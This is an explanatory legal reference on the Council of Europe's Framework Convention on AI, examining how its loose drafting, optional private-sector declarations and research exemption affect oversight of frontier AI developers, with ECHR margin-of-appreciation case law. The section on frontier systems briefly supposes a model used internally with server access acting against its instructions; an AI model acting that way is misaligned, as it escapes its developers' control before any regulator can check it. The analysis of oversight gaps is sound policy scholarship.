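# National discretion in a treaty on AI and human rights, and the oversight of frontier AI systems

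## The treaty, frontier systems and the meaning of national discretion

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (the AI Convention) is the first binding international treaty on AI. Its full title also names human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which are the main concerns of the Council itself. The Council is based in Strasbourg and has 46 European member states. It is separate from the European Union, though every EU country belongs to it. The Council's Committee of Ministers adopted the treaty on 17 May 2024, and the treaty opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024).

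Once the AI Convention is in force, each Party (a state, or the EU, that has ratified it) must "adopt or maintain" measures that keep the design, development and use of AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The measures must serve principles that include human dignity, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy and reliability. People whose rights an AI system has harmed must be able to complain to a competent authority. Each Party also needs some framework for finding and reducing risks, and at least one independent domestic body to oversee compliance. The duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, each Party chooses and declares how it will deal with the risks. The treaty does not cover national defence, and a Party need not apply it to activities that protect its national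 security.

According to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), the drafters intended the treaty to apply each Party's existing human rights obligations to AI without creating new ones.

The looseness is deliberate. The Lund University legal scholar Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, traces it to a feasibility study of December 2020. In that study, an expert committee compared an ordinary convention, with concrete obligations and rights for individuals, to a framework convention, which sets out broad principles and leaves states to work out the rest. The committee saw advantages in a framework convention because detailed rules might be premature, states would be more willing to bind themselves, and rigid regulation might obstruct innovation. Stoyanova also compares the drafts that the negotiators later published and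 finds that they lowered the level of protection, partly by deciding to regulate private companies only indirectly.

### Frontier systems and the states that host them

A frontier system is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time, so a model may leave the category within a year as stronger ones appear. Developers produce such a model by training, a process that adjusts billions of numerical parameters on very large amounts of data. They don't program its abilities directly, so they learn what it can do by testing it, and sometimes learn late. A model that can help someone break into computer networks has that ability as soon as training produces it, and anyone who steals the parameters can use it, whatever the company's plans for release. Companies also use new models internally before selling them, to write code and run experiments, often with access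 to the company's own computers. A model that acts against its instructions can do damage at this stage, before any customer or regulator has seen it. After release come the harms more familiar to human rights lawyers, such as discrimination, intrusive surveillance and fraud. A regulator whose powers begin at release therefore cannot oversee a model during training or during internal use before release.

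The AI Convention handles those early stages awkwardly. The drafters wanted to cover everything from a system's design to its retirement, and their examples of relevant activities include model building and testing. Yet Article 3(3) excludes research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing or similar work could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The text does not define "made available for use", so it is unclear whether the phrase covers a model that thousands of employees use every day inside the company that built it.

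The treaty reaches companies only through states, so its effect on frontier systems depends heavily on which host states join, meaning the states where frontier developers are based or train their models. The main host states are the United States, home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and China, home to DeepSeek and Moonshot. The United Kingdom is another, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

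### Signatures and ratifications

A state that has signed a treaty is obliged to carry it out only once the state has ratified it and the treaty is in force. The AI Convention needs ratification by five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states. It enters into force on the first day of the month after three months have passed since that condition was met.

Only the European Union has ratified the treaty so far. It did so on 15 May 2026, at a ministerial session in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). The EU counts towards the five required ratifications but is not a member state of the Council, so the treaty needs four more, at least three of them from member states. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch government's Treaty Database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, listed 21 signatories and only that one ratification. No later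 ratification appears to have been reported by early December 2026. The treaty is therefore not in force and binds nobody yet. Even if four qualifying signatories ratified before the end of December, it would enter into force only on 1 April 2027.

Fifteen of the signatories are Council of Europe states, including Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay have signed from outside, and the EU is the remaining signatory. The Council of Europe counts all members of the G7, the group of large advanced economies, among the signatories in one of its publicity leaflets. That is correct only if the EU's signature counts for France, Germany and Italy, since no EU country has signed in its own name. The three ratifications required from member states can come from the fifteen that have signed or from any other Council of Europe member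 that signs and ratifies, including EU countries and the four non-EU members that have not signed (Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye).

Progress among the fifteen looks slow. Switzerland signed in March 2025, and its justice ministry has until the end of 2026 to prepare a draft law for public consultation, according to Burkhalter (2026), in *Rechtliche Aspekte von KI*. The United Kingdom signed on the first day, and in June 2026 Lord Clement-Jones asked the government when it would ratify. In the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, the minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, begins her reply by describing the convention as flexible, with broad discretion for the states that join.

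None of the main host states is currently a party to the treaty. The United States and the United Kingdom could ratify whenever their own procedures allow. China cannot sign, because only Council members, the EU and states that took part in the negotiations may do so. It could accede only after the treaty is in force, and only if invited with the unanimous consent of the Parties. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), a study of the negotiations by the Berlin think tank GPPi, concludes that the treaty's future value depends partly on whether ratifications extend beyond Europe. Wider ratification matters more for frontier systems than for most other uses of AI because the leading models are trained mostly in the United States and China. By contrast, any harm from a welfare office's software occurs in the country that uses it, where it can also be regulated.

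The EU's ratification softens this somewhat. Its declaration covers companies that place AI systems on the EU market, make them available there or use them there, regardless of where the companies trained them. This includes an American model sold in Paris, but does not appear to include a model that a Californian company keeps for its own staff in California.

### The Strasbourg Court

Most of Europe's experience with national discretion comes from a much older treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR) of 1950. It binds all 46 members of the Council of Europe and protects rights such as life, private life, free expression and a fair trial. A person who believes that a member state has breached one of these rights can complain to the European Court of Human Rights (the Strasbourg Court) after trying that state's own courts. The Court's judgments bind the state concerned.

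That order reflects subsidiarity, the principle that states have the first duty to secure rights and the international court intervenes only when they fail. Most people who rely on the ECHR therefore never take a case to Strasbourg. In Britain they use the Human Rights Act 1998 in domestic courts, as Baroness Lloyd pointed out in a March 2026 written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Digital Technology* (2026).

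The AI Convention has no court of its own, and the Strasbourg Court does not enforce it. But Stoyanova argues that the AI Convention's principles can guide the development of human rights standards, and she notes that the Court routinely draws on other Council of Europe treaties when it interprets the ECHR. The AI Convention might therefore come to matter in a British or French case. It would not help anyone complain about the United States or China, the two largest host states, because the Court has no jurisdiction over them. The Strasbourg case law has no direct force in those two states, but it is a useful record of how an international reviewer has handled national choice over several decades.

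### Two kinds of discretion

National discretion is a state's freedom to decide how, and how far, to carry out an international obligation. It has two sources, and confusing them leads to errors in arguments about the AI Convention.

Negotiators wrote some national discretion into the treaty itself, before there was any state conduct to judge. Article 1(2) of the AI Convention requires "appropriate legislative, administrative or other measures", and the drafters explain that this gives Parties a "margin of flexibility" because their legal systems differ and the uses of AI vary so widely. A state that chooses an administrative measure over legislation does not breach the treaty by doing so, because the treaty allows both.

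The rest of a state's discretion comes afterwards, from the body that reviews what the state has done. Article 8 of the ECHR protects private life and permits interference only where it is "necessary in a democratic society". If a government defends a surveillance law as necessary, the Strasbourg Court can examine the question afresh, or it can accept the government's assessment so long as that assessment stays within certain bounds. The room the Court leaves is called the margin of appreciation, and it is wider in some cases than in others, even though the wording of Article 8 stays the same.

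The difference matters most when someone wants to reduce the discretion. To remove an option from the AI Convention, the Committee of Ministers must approve an amendment and then every Party must accept it, so a Party that likes the option can block the change by doing nothing. A court can narrow the margin it allows states in its next judgment, even if the losing state objects, and it can also widen it again. But this second kind of discretion has limits only where a reviewer has the power to find a breach. Under the AI Convention, the Parties will mostly discuss one another's reports in a conference, which can make recommendations but cannot find a Party in breach.

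The two kinds of discretion can also combine in a single clause. Article 16 obliges Parties to require testing of AI systems before first use "where appropriate". A host state might decide that testing is never appropriate for general-purpose models because they have no fixed purpose to test against. The text leaves that decision to the state. If a reviewer also defers to the state's judgment, the duty to require testing has no practical effect for these models, even though it remains in the treaty.

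Stoyanova reads the treaty as abstract, with no fixed categories of risk like those in the EU's AI Act, but argues that its obligations are no less robust for that, because Parties must meet them consistently with human rights law. The argument has force in Europe, where a court gives that law content case by case, although she acknowledges that human rights standards are not yet very precise on AI. Outside Europe, the meaning of the same wording depends on whatever human rights obligations the Party already has.

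### A test for effective oversight

How much discretion is too much depends on what has to survive it. The yardstick here is effective oversight. The test for it is this reference's own, and no treaty or court has adopted it. A frontier developer is under effective oversight when three conditions hold together:

1. The law puts a binding duty on the developer.
2. An independent body is able to check whether the developer meets that duty.
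3. A breach has a consequence for the developer.

Each condition excludes something commonly called oversight in politics. A company's public promise to test its models, even if sincere, fails the first condition because the company can withdraw it. The second excludes self-assessment and regulators that may read only what the company chooses to publish, because being "able to check" includes having access to the relevant documents and systems, and staff who understand them. A reporting law with expert inspectors fails the third if it provides no penalties, no power to order the company to stop and no liability.

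The test is deliberately easy to pass. A state could pass by imposing a binding duty to file a trivial form, so passing does not show that it regulates well. But if a state fails, nobody outside the company can make the company do anything.

Oversight is hollow when a state can comply fully with the treaty while no frontier developer on its territory meets all three parts. This definition concerns what the treaty guarantees if a government would rather do little. A host state might still have strict laws of its own, and Article 22 leaves every Party free to give more protection than the treaty requires.

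A host state could ratify the treaty and then rely on its existing discrimination and data protection law, some non-binding guidance for AI companies and an industry agreement on testing, all of which the drafters list as possible ways to implement the treaty. It could name its human rights commission as the independent body that Article 26 requires and give it proper powers and resources. But Article 26 has that body oversee the treaty's obligations "as given effect by the Parties", and this state would have placed no binding duty on frontier developers as such. The commission could pursue a biased hiring tool, but it would have nothing to enforce against a company that trains a dangerous model and uses it internally.

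The best objection to this example is that it would not be full compliance. Article 1(2) also requires measures to match the severity and probability of the harm, so a state that recognised a grave risk from frontier systems and responded only with guidance would struggle to defend itself. The force of this objection depends on who assesses the risk. According to the drafters, the state itself does, and it also decides how to balance the competing interests and may take its "national agenda for artificial intelligence" into account.

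## Choices that the treaty's text leaves to states

Under Article 1(2), measures must be "graduated and differentiated" by risk, and each Party assesses the risk for itself. The Council of Europe's explanatory report describes a process in which a Party first assesses the risks of AI in a given context, then decides whether its existing law can deal with them, and changes the law if it finds a gap. This limits a Party's discretion somewhat, because a government that had never examined frontier systems could hardly claim to have fitted its measures to them. However, the Party has nearly complete discretion over the form of its response. Because the usual duty is to "adopt or maintain" measures, it may conclude that the laws it had before ratifying are enough.

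Article 16, on risk management, also lets each Party choose who assesses the risks of AI systems. A Party may classify systems by risk in law. It may also leave the assessment to the companies and agencies responsible for each system, and require it only for categories chosen in advance. A host state could therefore let the developer of a frontier model assess it, or leave general-purpose models out of those categories. The state would have to justify the omission as proportionate to the risk, but no body under the treaty can rule on whether it is.

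### Remedies, bans and federal states

Article 14 obliges a Party to provide remedies for human rights violations "to the extent remedies are required by its international obligations". The strength of the duty therefore depends on the other treaties the Party has joined. The duty is substantial for Norway, since Article 13 of the ECHR guarantees an effective remedy before a national authority. For the United States, the main source of the duty would be the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty that it ratified in 1992 with a declaration that the Covenant's rights are not self-executing. People therefore cannot rely on those rights in American courts without further legislation.

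The article also sets thresholds, which each Party interprets for itself. An AI system must be documented only if it could "significantly affect human rights", and people must receive enough information to contest a decision only if AI made it or "substantially informed" it. Stoyanova objects that human rights law does not divide harms into ordinary and significant ones before granting a remedy; severity affects only how elaborate the procedure must be. Frontier systems raise a further difficulty, because much of the article is written for people with a decision to contest, such as a loan applicant rejected by a bank's software. The patients of a hospital whose network an intruder has broken into with a stolen model have no such decision to contest.

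Article 16(4), on bans and moratoria, leaves each Party to judge whether a use of AI is incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, and whether to respond with a ban, a moratorium or something milder. The Party's only firm duty is to assess the need for such measures, and that duty does not arise if the government considers no use incompatible. The provision covers only uses of AI, so a halt to the training of a dangerous model would fall outside it, although a Party could impose one under its own law.

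Under Article 33, a federal state may reserve the right to take on the treaty's obligations only as far as its division of powers allows, provided that the treaty applies to its central government. On matters that belong to the constituent states, the federal government need only inform them of the treaty's provisions and encourage them to act. The treaty permits no other reservation. This one would matter a good deal for American police forces and schools, which state and local governments run, but less for frontier developers, because Congress can regulate companies that do business across state lines.

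### Private companies and the three declarations

The choice with the greatest consequences for frontier systems is in Article 3(1)(b). A company acting for a public authority, such as a developer that runs a benefits system for a ministry, must meet the same standards as the authority. For all other company activity, a Party must "address risks and impacts" in a manner that conforms with the treaty's object and purpose. It can do this by applying Chapters II to VI of the treaty to private companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". Those chapters contain the general duties, the principles, remedies, risk management and some rules on implementation. The Party must declare its choice and may amend it at any time.

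It is unclear how much the two options differ. According to the explanatory report, every Party must address risks from private actors, but it does not necessarily have to legislate and may rely on administrative and voluntary measures. The drafters' comment covers the whole provision, and Stoyanova finds the options hard to tell apart. However, a Party that applies Chapters II to VI seems to need to be able to point to some measure for each obligation in them, including documenting and monitoring risks, while a Party that takes other measures seems to have only the general duty.

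By late October 2026 three signatories had filed declarations on private actors, and the Dutch Treaty Database reproduces their wording. When Norway signed in September 2024, it declared in a single sentence that it would apply "the principles and obligations set forth in Chapters II to VI" to "activities of private actors", with no limit by type of company, stage of development or place.

The European Union, which filed its declaration with its ratification in May 2026, uses the same phrase about Chapters II to VI but then narrows it to activities of private actors "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the European Union. This wording omits design, development and testing, which the drafters list among the stages of a system's life. The EU says it will apply the treaty "through the implementation of" its AI Act, adding only that other EU law "may also apply".

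A broader reading of the EU's sentence is grammatically possible but hard to sustain. The words about the market describe the private actors, so they could identify which companies are covered without limiting which of their activities count. On that reading, a developer that sells one model in the EU would bring all its work under the declaration, including the training of its next model. But the EU undertook to apply the treaty through the AI Act, so a company's duties under the declaration can hardly go further than the Act does.

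Ukraine chose the other option when it signed in May 2025. It declared that it "shall take other appropriate measures" with respect to private entities, and the rest of the sentence repeats Article 3(1)(b). Ukraine names no law, regulator or deadline. This probably satisfies the duty to file a declaration, since the treaty requires a Party only to choose between two courses, but companies in Ukraine cannot learn from it what rules they will face. The drafters expected the approaches of such Parties to develop over time, but the treaty sets no deadline for this.

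The Council's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE), whose members come from the national parliaments of the 46 member states, wanted all of those states to apply the treaty fully to private actors. In its opinion on the finished draft, the Assembly recalled that it had always considered private actors to be within the treaty's scope. *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*, a summary by the digital policy research group CAIDP, adds that the Assembly called on member states to recognise the treaty's full applicability to private actors when they ratified. The Assembly also proposed amendments to narrow the national security exemption and to allow bans on uses of AI that are incompatible with human rights. The opinion did not bind the governments, and they adopted the treaty with the exemption and the choice over private actors in place. Of the fifteen member states that have signed, only Norway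 has made the declaration the Assembly asked for.

### Security, defence and research

The treaty does not cover national defence, because the Council of Europe's founding statute excludes defence from the organisation's work. The national security exemption in Article 3(2) is optional, and exempt activities must still comply with international law. The drafters attach the exemption to the activity, not to the organisation that carries it out. If a host state's intelligence agency buys a frontier model, the state may choose not to apply the treaty to the agency's use of it, but the treaty still covers the developer's sales to banks and hospitals.

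Nobody enforces that boundary, which would otherwise be clear enough. The treaty does not define national security, and a government that regards its leading AI companies as strategic assets has a reason to interpret the term broadly. It might, for instance, treat all testing of a model's hacking abilities as a security matter.

The research exemption in Article 3(3), which covers systems "not yet made available for use", partly delays the treaty's application. The drafters intended that once a system becomes available it would "in principle" have to comply with the treaty, including in its design and development. A regulator could then examine how the company trained the model and what it tested. For recruitment software the delay does little harm, since the software affects no applicant until an employer installs it.

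### A model used inside the company

Suppose a company finishes training a frontier model in January and releases it in July. In between, several thousand employees use the model to write software and run experiments, and it has access to the company's servers.

Whether the treaty applies in those months depends first on the phrase "made available for use". The drafters group "supply" with "making the systems available for use" in their list of the stages of a system's life, and place both before deployment. This suggests that the phrase means handing the system to a user, but the drafters did not say whether an employee counts as one. If employees count, the exemption for this model ends in January; otherwise it may last until July.

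Even then the exemption covers only research and development. Using the model to write billing software is not research on an AI system, but using it to design the model's successor is. That work would be exempt on either reading, since nobody has made the successor available to anyone. The treaty might therefore cover routine internal use, which worries safety researchers least, but not the design of new models, which worries them most. The exemption does not apply if testing or similar work could interfere with human rights. A model able to reach outside networks might meet that condition, but the state would decide whether it did.

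If the treaty does apply, a Party with Norway's declaration must have measures that ensure adequate transparency and oversight requirements, accountability for harm, and a framework for finding and reducing risks. These cover much of what a regulator would want to know about the model between January and July. But they don't guarantee effective oversight, because the first part of the test, a binding duty on the developer, depends on the form of measures the Party chooses. The drafters' examples of oversight include laws, but also recommendations, ethical guidelines and codes of practice. The independent body that the treaty requires could enforce only what the Party had enacted. On the third part of the test, the drafters read the accountability article as covering the prevention of harm as well as responsibility for it, but they do not say what must happen to a company that ignores a risk.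 A Party could encourage prevention through guidance and keep penalties for actual harm, and a company that skipped a test without hurting anyone would then face no consequence. The treaty leaves Norway to decide whether to legislate. It may well do so, and the company could then be under effective oversight from January.

Under the EU's declaration, the answer depends on where the employees work. If they work in Paris, the company is "using" an AI system in the European Union and the declaration's wording covers it, but if they work in California, the wording does not cover it until the company offers the model in the EU. In both cases the content comes from the AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models fall mainly on companies that place them on the EU market. From July the company has binding duties, a regulator that can check them and possible fines, so it passes all three parts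 of the test. Between January and July, it is doubtful that the company passes the first part, even if the employees work in Paris.

A Party that makes the same declaration as Ukraine must address the risks but can choose how. It could encourage developers to sign an industry code on internal testing and report this as its measure. Developers would then have no binding duty, an independent body would have nothing to enforce, and a company could abandon the code without penalty.

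This choice is limited, at least in Europe. Article 3(1)(b) forbids a Party from using it to reduce its existing human rights obligations, and Stoyanova reads the provision as creating a positive obligation, meaning that a state must act to protect people's rights, including against private companies. The Strasbourg Court has developed such obligations under the ECHR, which binds Ukraine. If the Ukrainian government knew of a grave danger and pointed to a voluntary code as its response, it would therefore risk losing a case there. A host state outside the Council of Europe could file the same declaration without that risk.

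### How the text loosened

The same company would have faced stricter rules under the first public draft, the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a proposal by the chair of the negotiating committee dated 30 June 2022. The draft required each Party to take the necessary measures "in its domestic legislation", whereas the final text accepts "legislative, administrative or other measures". The draft covered AI activities "regardless of whether these activities are undertaken by public or private actors" and excluded only systems used for national defence. Its Article 5 covered research as well as design and development.

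For systems posing significant risk, the Zero Draft obliged Parties to require AI providers and users to take preventive and mitigating measures and keep records. National supervisory authorities would oversee compliance, and each Party had to make a moratorium or ban possible where a risk was unacceptable and nothing else would reduce it. A state that carried this out would have put its developers under a binding duty, with a supervisor and a possible sanction, so the draft came close to guaranteeing all three parts of the test. Its main gap concerned general-purpose models, because the method for identifying significant risk was based on a system's "concrete applications", which a developer may not yet have settled when it first uses a model internally.

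Stoyanova traces how the text then loosened from draft to draft. The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), published early that year, dropped the tiers of risk, the supervisors' power to ban systems, and a list of practices that states would have had to ban, such as certain kinds of social scoring. It still applied to private companies.

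The Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (July 2023) deleted the defined terms "AI provider", "AI user" and "AI subject". Without "AI provider" and "AI user", the treaty no longer regulated companies directly, and removing "AI subject" eliminated most of its specific individual rights, such as the right to have a human review a decision. The draft also dropped a requirement that public authorities examine necessity and proportionality before using AI, and it replaced "supervisory authorities" with "oversight mechanisms". By December 2023 the negotiators had also removed the reference to supervision.

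Some changes strengthened states' obligations. The December draft added the labelling of AI-generated content to the article on transparency, and civil society groups secured the requirement in Article 16 to assess the impact of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

The chair and the secretariat wrote the two Zero Drafts, and the July text was the first to follow a reading by the states. Some of the changes between drafts therefore reflect the difference between what officials in Strasbourg proposed and what governments were ever prepared to sign, rather than a retreat by governments from something they had accepted.

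The loosening also fits the 2020 feasibility study, which raised the concern that detailed rules might come too early. The Zero Draft's preamble already envisaged further instruments for particular sectors, which could later add detail to the treaty's general principles. But the feasibility study also found a gap in existing law, because human rights are worded too broadly to settle many questions about AI, and it proposed to spell them out. Stoyanova finds that the treaty does not do so. Article 4 simply refers each Party back to its existing human rights obligations.

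### The United States and the European Commission

It is hard to establish who asked for each change. The drafting group met in confidence, and in April 2025 the committee's secretariat told Stoyanova that the positions of individual states were not public. The fullest account is the GPPi study, whose lead author is Wade Hoxtell. It is based partly on seven anonymous interviews, including two with members of the negotiating committee's bureau and one with a representative of the European Commission, which negotiated for the EU. The interviewees had their own positions to defend, but their accounts agree on the main points.

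By this account, the Commission and the United States dominated the talks, although the United States was an observer without a vote. The Commission was waiting for the AI Act to take shape and slowed the talks until it received a mandate in November 2022, so serious negotiations did not begin until spring 2023. American officials had no general federal law on AI to work from. The Biden administration could direct federal agencies and their contractors by executive order, and it was willing to accept binding rules for them, but it made clear from the beginning that it would not accept such rules for private companies.

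The Commission wanted the treaty to cover private companies unless a state opted out. The United States, supported by Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, wanted it to cover them only if a state opted in. Hoxtell concludes that the American model prevailed and that the Commission obtained the compulsory declaration in return. That is broadly right, but the study sometimes describes the treaty as if it excluded the private sector. Every Party has to address the risks that companies create, though it is allowed to do so weakly.

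The United States and the EU reversed roles on national security, and the treaty's exemption for it owes more to the EU. American officials wanted the treaty to cover national security, partly because governments that abuse human rights would then find it harder to join. EU member states were insisting at the time that the AI Act not cover it, and they gave the Commission no mandate to include it in the treaty.

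Research and development caused less argument. Officials on most sides resisted prescriptive rules because they feared harming innovation. They held that the treaty should concentrate on use and deployment, where they thought the risks to human rights materialise. That view is reasonable for a welfare algorithm but much less convincing for a model that can already act on a company's servers before it is deployed outside the company.

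The EU could be flexible because the AI Act would bind companies selling in the EU whatever the treaty contained. The Commission, along with Germany, France, Spain and several other member states, put wide participation ahead of an ambitious text. Companies seem to have concluded that the treaty would matter little to them, since their attendance at the committee's plenary meetings fell considerably after the July 2023 draft came out.

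### Whether the wider reach was worth the weaker text

Hoxtell judges that these compromises made the treaty weaker but gave it a wider reach. The committee's chair, Thomas Schneider, defended them in an essay for the London think tank Chatham House, arguing that AI regulation needs to be global but still let each jurisdiction tailor its laws to local circumstances. The weakness is visible in the text, but the wider reach is so far mostly a forecast. The United States signed, and according to its negotiators it would not have signed a treaty that covered companies automatically. But the only Party that has ratified is the EU, which had the AI Act and did not need the flexibility for itself. Hoxtell considers American ratification highly unlikely under the Trump administration. Governments gave up direct rules for companies to attract more members, but the two largest host states have not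 joined.

The forecast may still come true. Hoxtell's model is the Council's Budapest Convention on Cybercrime of 2001, which spread well beyond Europe and remains in use because its drafters did not tie it to particular technologies. The comparison supports the forecast less than it seems to, because the Budapest Convention also imposes definite duties. It requires its Parties to criminalise specified acts, such as illegal access to a computer. Its success is therefore no evidence that a treaty has to be vague to spread.

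Stoyanova argues that abstract duties need not be weaker by comparing the treaty with the AI Act, whose stricter rules apply to systems it classes as high-risk. A company can avoid that classification by showing, for instance, that its system performs only a "narrow procedural task", even in a sensitive area such as asylum. The treaty has no such classes, so its obligations apply to every system within its scope. This is a persuasive criticism of the AI Act, but the treaty also contains qualifiers that let states limit their obligations, such as "significantly", "as appropriate" and "seek to ensure", several of which she identifies. A regulator and a court can interpret the AI Act's exemptions against a company, whereas each state interprets the treaty's qualifiers for itself.

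Her argument also relies on human rights law, which is most developed for cases where a public authority has decided something about a person. When she wrote, the Strasbourg Court had not yet ruled on harm from an AI system. The company in the example has made no decision about anyone, but between January and July its model may put a great many people at risk without affecting any identifiable person. Existing human rights law gives a government little precise guidance on what it must require of the company in that situation.

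## How a court decides how much room to leave a state

When human rights law gives a government little precise guidance, much depends on how wide a margin of appreciation the Strasbourg Court allows it.

The ECHR of 1950 did not mention a margin of appreciation. Judges developed the doctrine, as the Court's former president Dean Spielmann acknowledges in *Allowing the Right Margin* (2017). It began in the 1950s, when the European Commission of Human Rights, which then screened complaints before they reached the Court, used it to assess British emergency measures in Cyprus.

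### The steps of a case

The European Court of Human Rights still cites its reasoning from *Handyside v United Kingdom*, decided in 1976. Richard Handyside had published an English edition of *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a Danish handbook for pupils that included a section on sex. Police seized more than a thousand copies in 1971, and English courts fined him under the obscenity laws and had the books destroyed. He complained that this breached Article 10 of the ECHR, on freedom of expression.

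The judges began by asking whether the state had interfered with a right, which Britain did not dispute. They checked that the interference had a basis in law and pursued an aim allowed under Article 10, in this case the protection of morals. They then had to decide whether the interference was "necessary in a democratic society", and here the Court's role was disputed. The British government and most of the Commission thought the Court should ask only whether the English courts had acted reasonably, in good faith and within their margin. A minority of the Commission thought the judges should examine the book directly and decide for themselves.

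The Court found no uniform European conception of morals and held that national authorities were in principle better placed to judge what morals required, because of their "direct and continuous contact with the vital forces of their countries". But it added that the margin "goes hand in hand with a European supervision". The judges would look at the whole case and ask whether the state's reasons were "relevant and sufficient" and its measures proportionate to the aim. They found no breach, by 13 votes to one, because the book was meant for readers aged 12 to 18 and some passages could have encouraged them to break the law. They reached this result even though the book was on sale in a dozen or so other European countries.

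Later cases about restrictions follow much the same order, but if the complaint is that the state failed to protect someone, there is no interference to justify. The Court instead asks whether the state had a duty to act and whether it struck a fair balance between that person and the community. According to McGoldrick's *A Defence of the Margin of Appreciation* (2016), states then have a wide margin in choosing what steps to take. A complaint about a frontier system would normally take this form, because a company trained the model and the state only allowed it. A government that had done little would therefore start with an advantage, although the Court's cases on dangerous industry show that states cannot choose to do nothing.

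### A narrower margin

Three years after *Handyside*, Britain lost a case under the same treaty article. *The Sunday Times* had prepared an article on how the company Distillers came to market thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects. While the families' claims against Distillers were still pending, the House of Lords barred the newspaper from publishing it, mainly because the article would prejudge whether Distillers had been negligent.

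In *Sunday Times v United Kingdom* (1979), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that protecting the authority of the judiciary was a legitimate aim, but it left Britain less room than it had in *Handyside*. It called the authority of the judiciary a "far more objective notion" than morals and found a fair amount of common ground about it among European states. It also held that its review went beyond checking whether a state had acted reasonably, carefully and in good faith.

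The judges then examined the facts in detail, which they would hardly have done under a wide margin. The draft article was moderate in tone, Parliament and the press had already debated the affair, and the litigation had been stuck for years. The English courts had lifted the injunction in 1976 while some claims were still open, which made the judges wonder whether it had ever been necessary. They found a violation by 11 votes to 9, as The Spectator (1979) reported.

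### What widens and narrows the margin

The aim of the measure, which distinguished these two cases, is only one factor the Court considers. McGoldrick's survey of the case law yields roughly the following list.

| What the Court considers | Points to a wider margin | Points to a narrower margin |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Protection of morals | Authority of the judiciary |
| Interest at stake | Commercial interests | Personal identity or autonomy, or the core of a right |
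| Subject | Economic, social or environmental policy | Speech on matters of public interest |
| People affected | The population in general | Groups with a history of discrimination |
| Task of the state | Balancing competing rights, or choosing how to protect people | Justifying different treatment by race, sex or sexual orientation |
| National decision | Parliament and courts weighed the interests closely | Nobody weighed them |
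| Practice of other European states | Disagreement | Broad agreement |

The Court has no formula for cases in which these factors conflict. *Alajos Kiss v Hungary* (2010) concerned a law that took the vote from everyone under guardianship. The Court accepted that states generally have a wide margin over voting rules, but examined this law strictly because it treated people with mental disabilities as a single class, and ruled against Hungary. *Animal Defenders International v United Kingdom* (2013) concerned a ban on political advertising in broadcasting. All 17 judges agreed that the margin was narrow, but nine upheld the ban, giving considerable weight to how thoroughly Parliament and the British courts had examined it.

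The width of the margin mostly affects how strong the state's reasons must be. With a wide margin, the Court may uphold a measure unless it is "devoid of reasonable foundation", while with a narrow one the state must produce very weighty reasons. McGoldrick notes that in many cases the Court has granted a wide margin and still found a violation, usually because the measure was disproportionate.

For frontier systems, the factors conflict. Deciding how strictly to regulate AI developers is a matter of economic policy, it involves balancing competing interests, and European states have no settled practice on it. These factors suggest a wide margin. The seriousness of the possible harm suggests a narrower one, as does a remark in *S and Marper v United Kingdom* (2008), a case about police keeping the DNA of people who had not been convicted. The Court said that a state claiming a pioneer role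 in new technologies "bears special responsibility for striking the right balance". Britain, which presents itself as a leader in AI, fits that description. But in *Marper* the state was using the technology itself, and it is unclear whether the Court would say the same of a state that merely hosts private developers.

### Finding no violation and declining to decide

*Two Concepts of the Margin of Appreciation*, a 2006 article by the legal philosopher George Letsas, distinguishes two things the Court can mean when it concludes that a state stayed within its margin. In the substantive sense, the Court has weighed the individual's interest against the public's and concluded that the state violated no right. In the structural sense, the Court leaves the question of whether the state violated a right to the national authorities, for example because it is politically sensitive or because European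 states disagree about it, and the complaint fails whether or not there was a violation.

Only the structural margin threatens oversight. Suppose the Court examined a British decision to rely on voluntary testing by AI developers, reviewed the evidence of risk, and held that Britain had done enough. The standard might be too low, but an outside body would have applied it, and the next complainant could bring better evidence. If the Court instead held that assessing AI risk was a matter for the British authorities, nobody outside Britain would have checked whether the government had good reason to require so little of the companies.

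A lenient substantive ruling can also do damage. McGoldrick concedes that states may lower their own protection after the Court finds no violation on the basis of the margin, but they have no legal reason to do so. *The Margin of Appreciation Doctrine* (Tsarapatsanis, 2015) describes the margin as underenforcement, meaning that the Court stops short of enforcing the full extent of a right because of the limits of its own role and competence. On that view, a government that wins in Strasbourg may still owe people more than the Court required.

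Most judgments mix the two kinds of margin, which makes them hard to tell apart in practice. In *Dogru v France* (2008), about a pupil excluded from school for wearing a headscarf in sports lessons, the Court stressed the special role of national decision-makers. It also gave reasons of its own, including the pressure that religious symbols can put on other pupils. The Court rarely defers completely, and when it does, it is mostly to national courts on findings of fact and the interpretation of national law.

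One form of near-complete deference could matter for AI in the EU. In *Bosphorus Airways v Ireland* (2005), Ireland had impounded an aircraft because a European regulation required it to. The Court presumed that a state respects the ECHR when it does no more than carry out such obligations, unless the protection of rights is "manifestly deficient". Under the AI Act, the European Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models, and the EU is not a party to the ECHR. If someone complained in Strasbourg that France had failed to stop a dangerous model, France might reply that it had no power to act, and the Court might not examine the complaint much further. It would probably look more closely at anything EU law leaves to France, which may include a company's internal use of a model it has not released.

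### Deference to careful parliaments and courts

The Court pays increasing attention to how a national decision was made, an approach called process-based review. In *Dickson v United Kingdom* (2007), a prisoner and his wife challenged a policy that had denied them artificial insemination. The Court ruled against Britain. It found no evidence that the minister had weighed the couple's interests when setting the policy, and Parliament had never considered the policy because it was not in primary legislation. Hungary's parliament had likewise never weighed the voting ban in *Alajos Kiss*.

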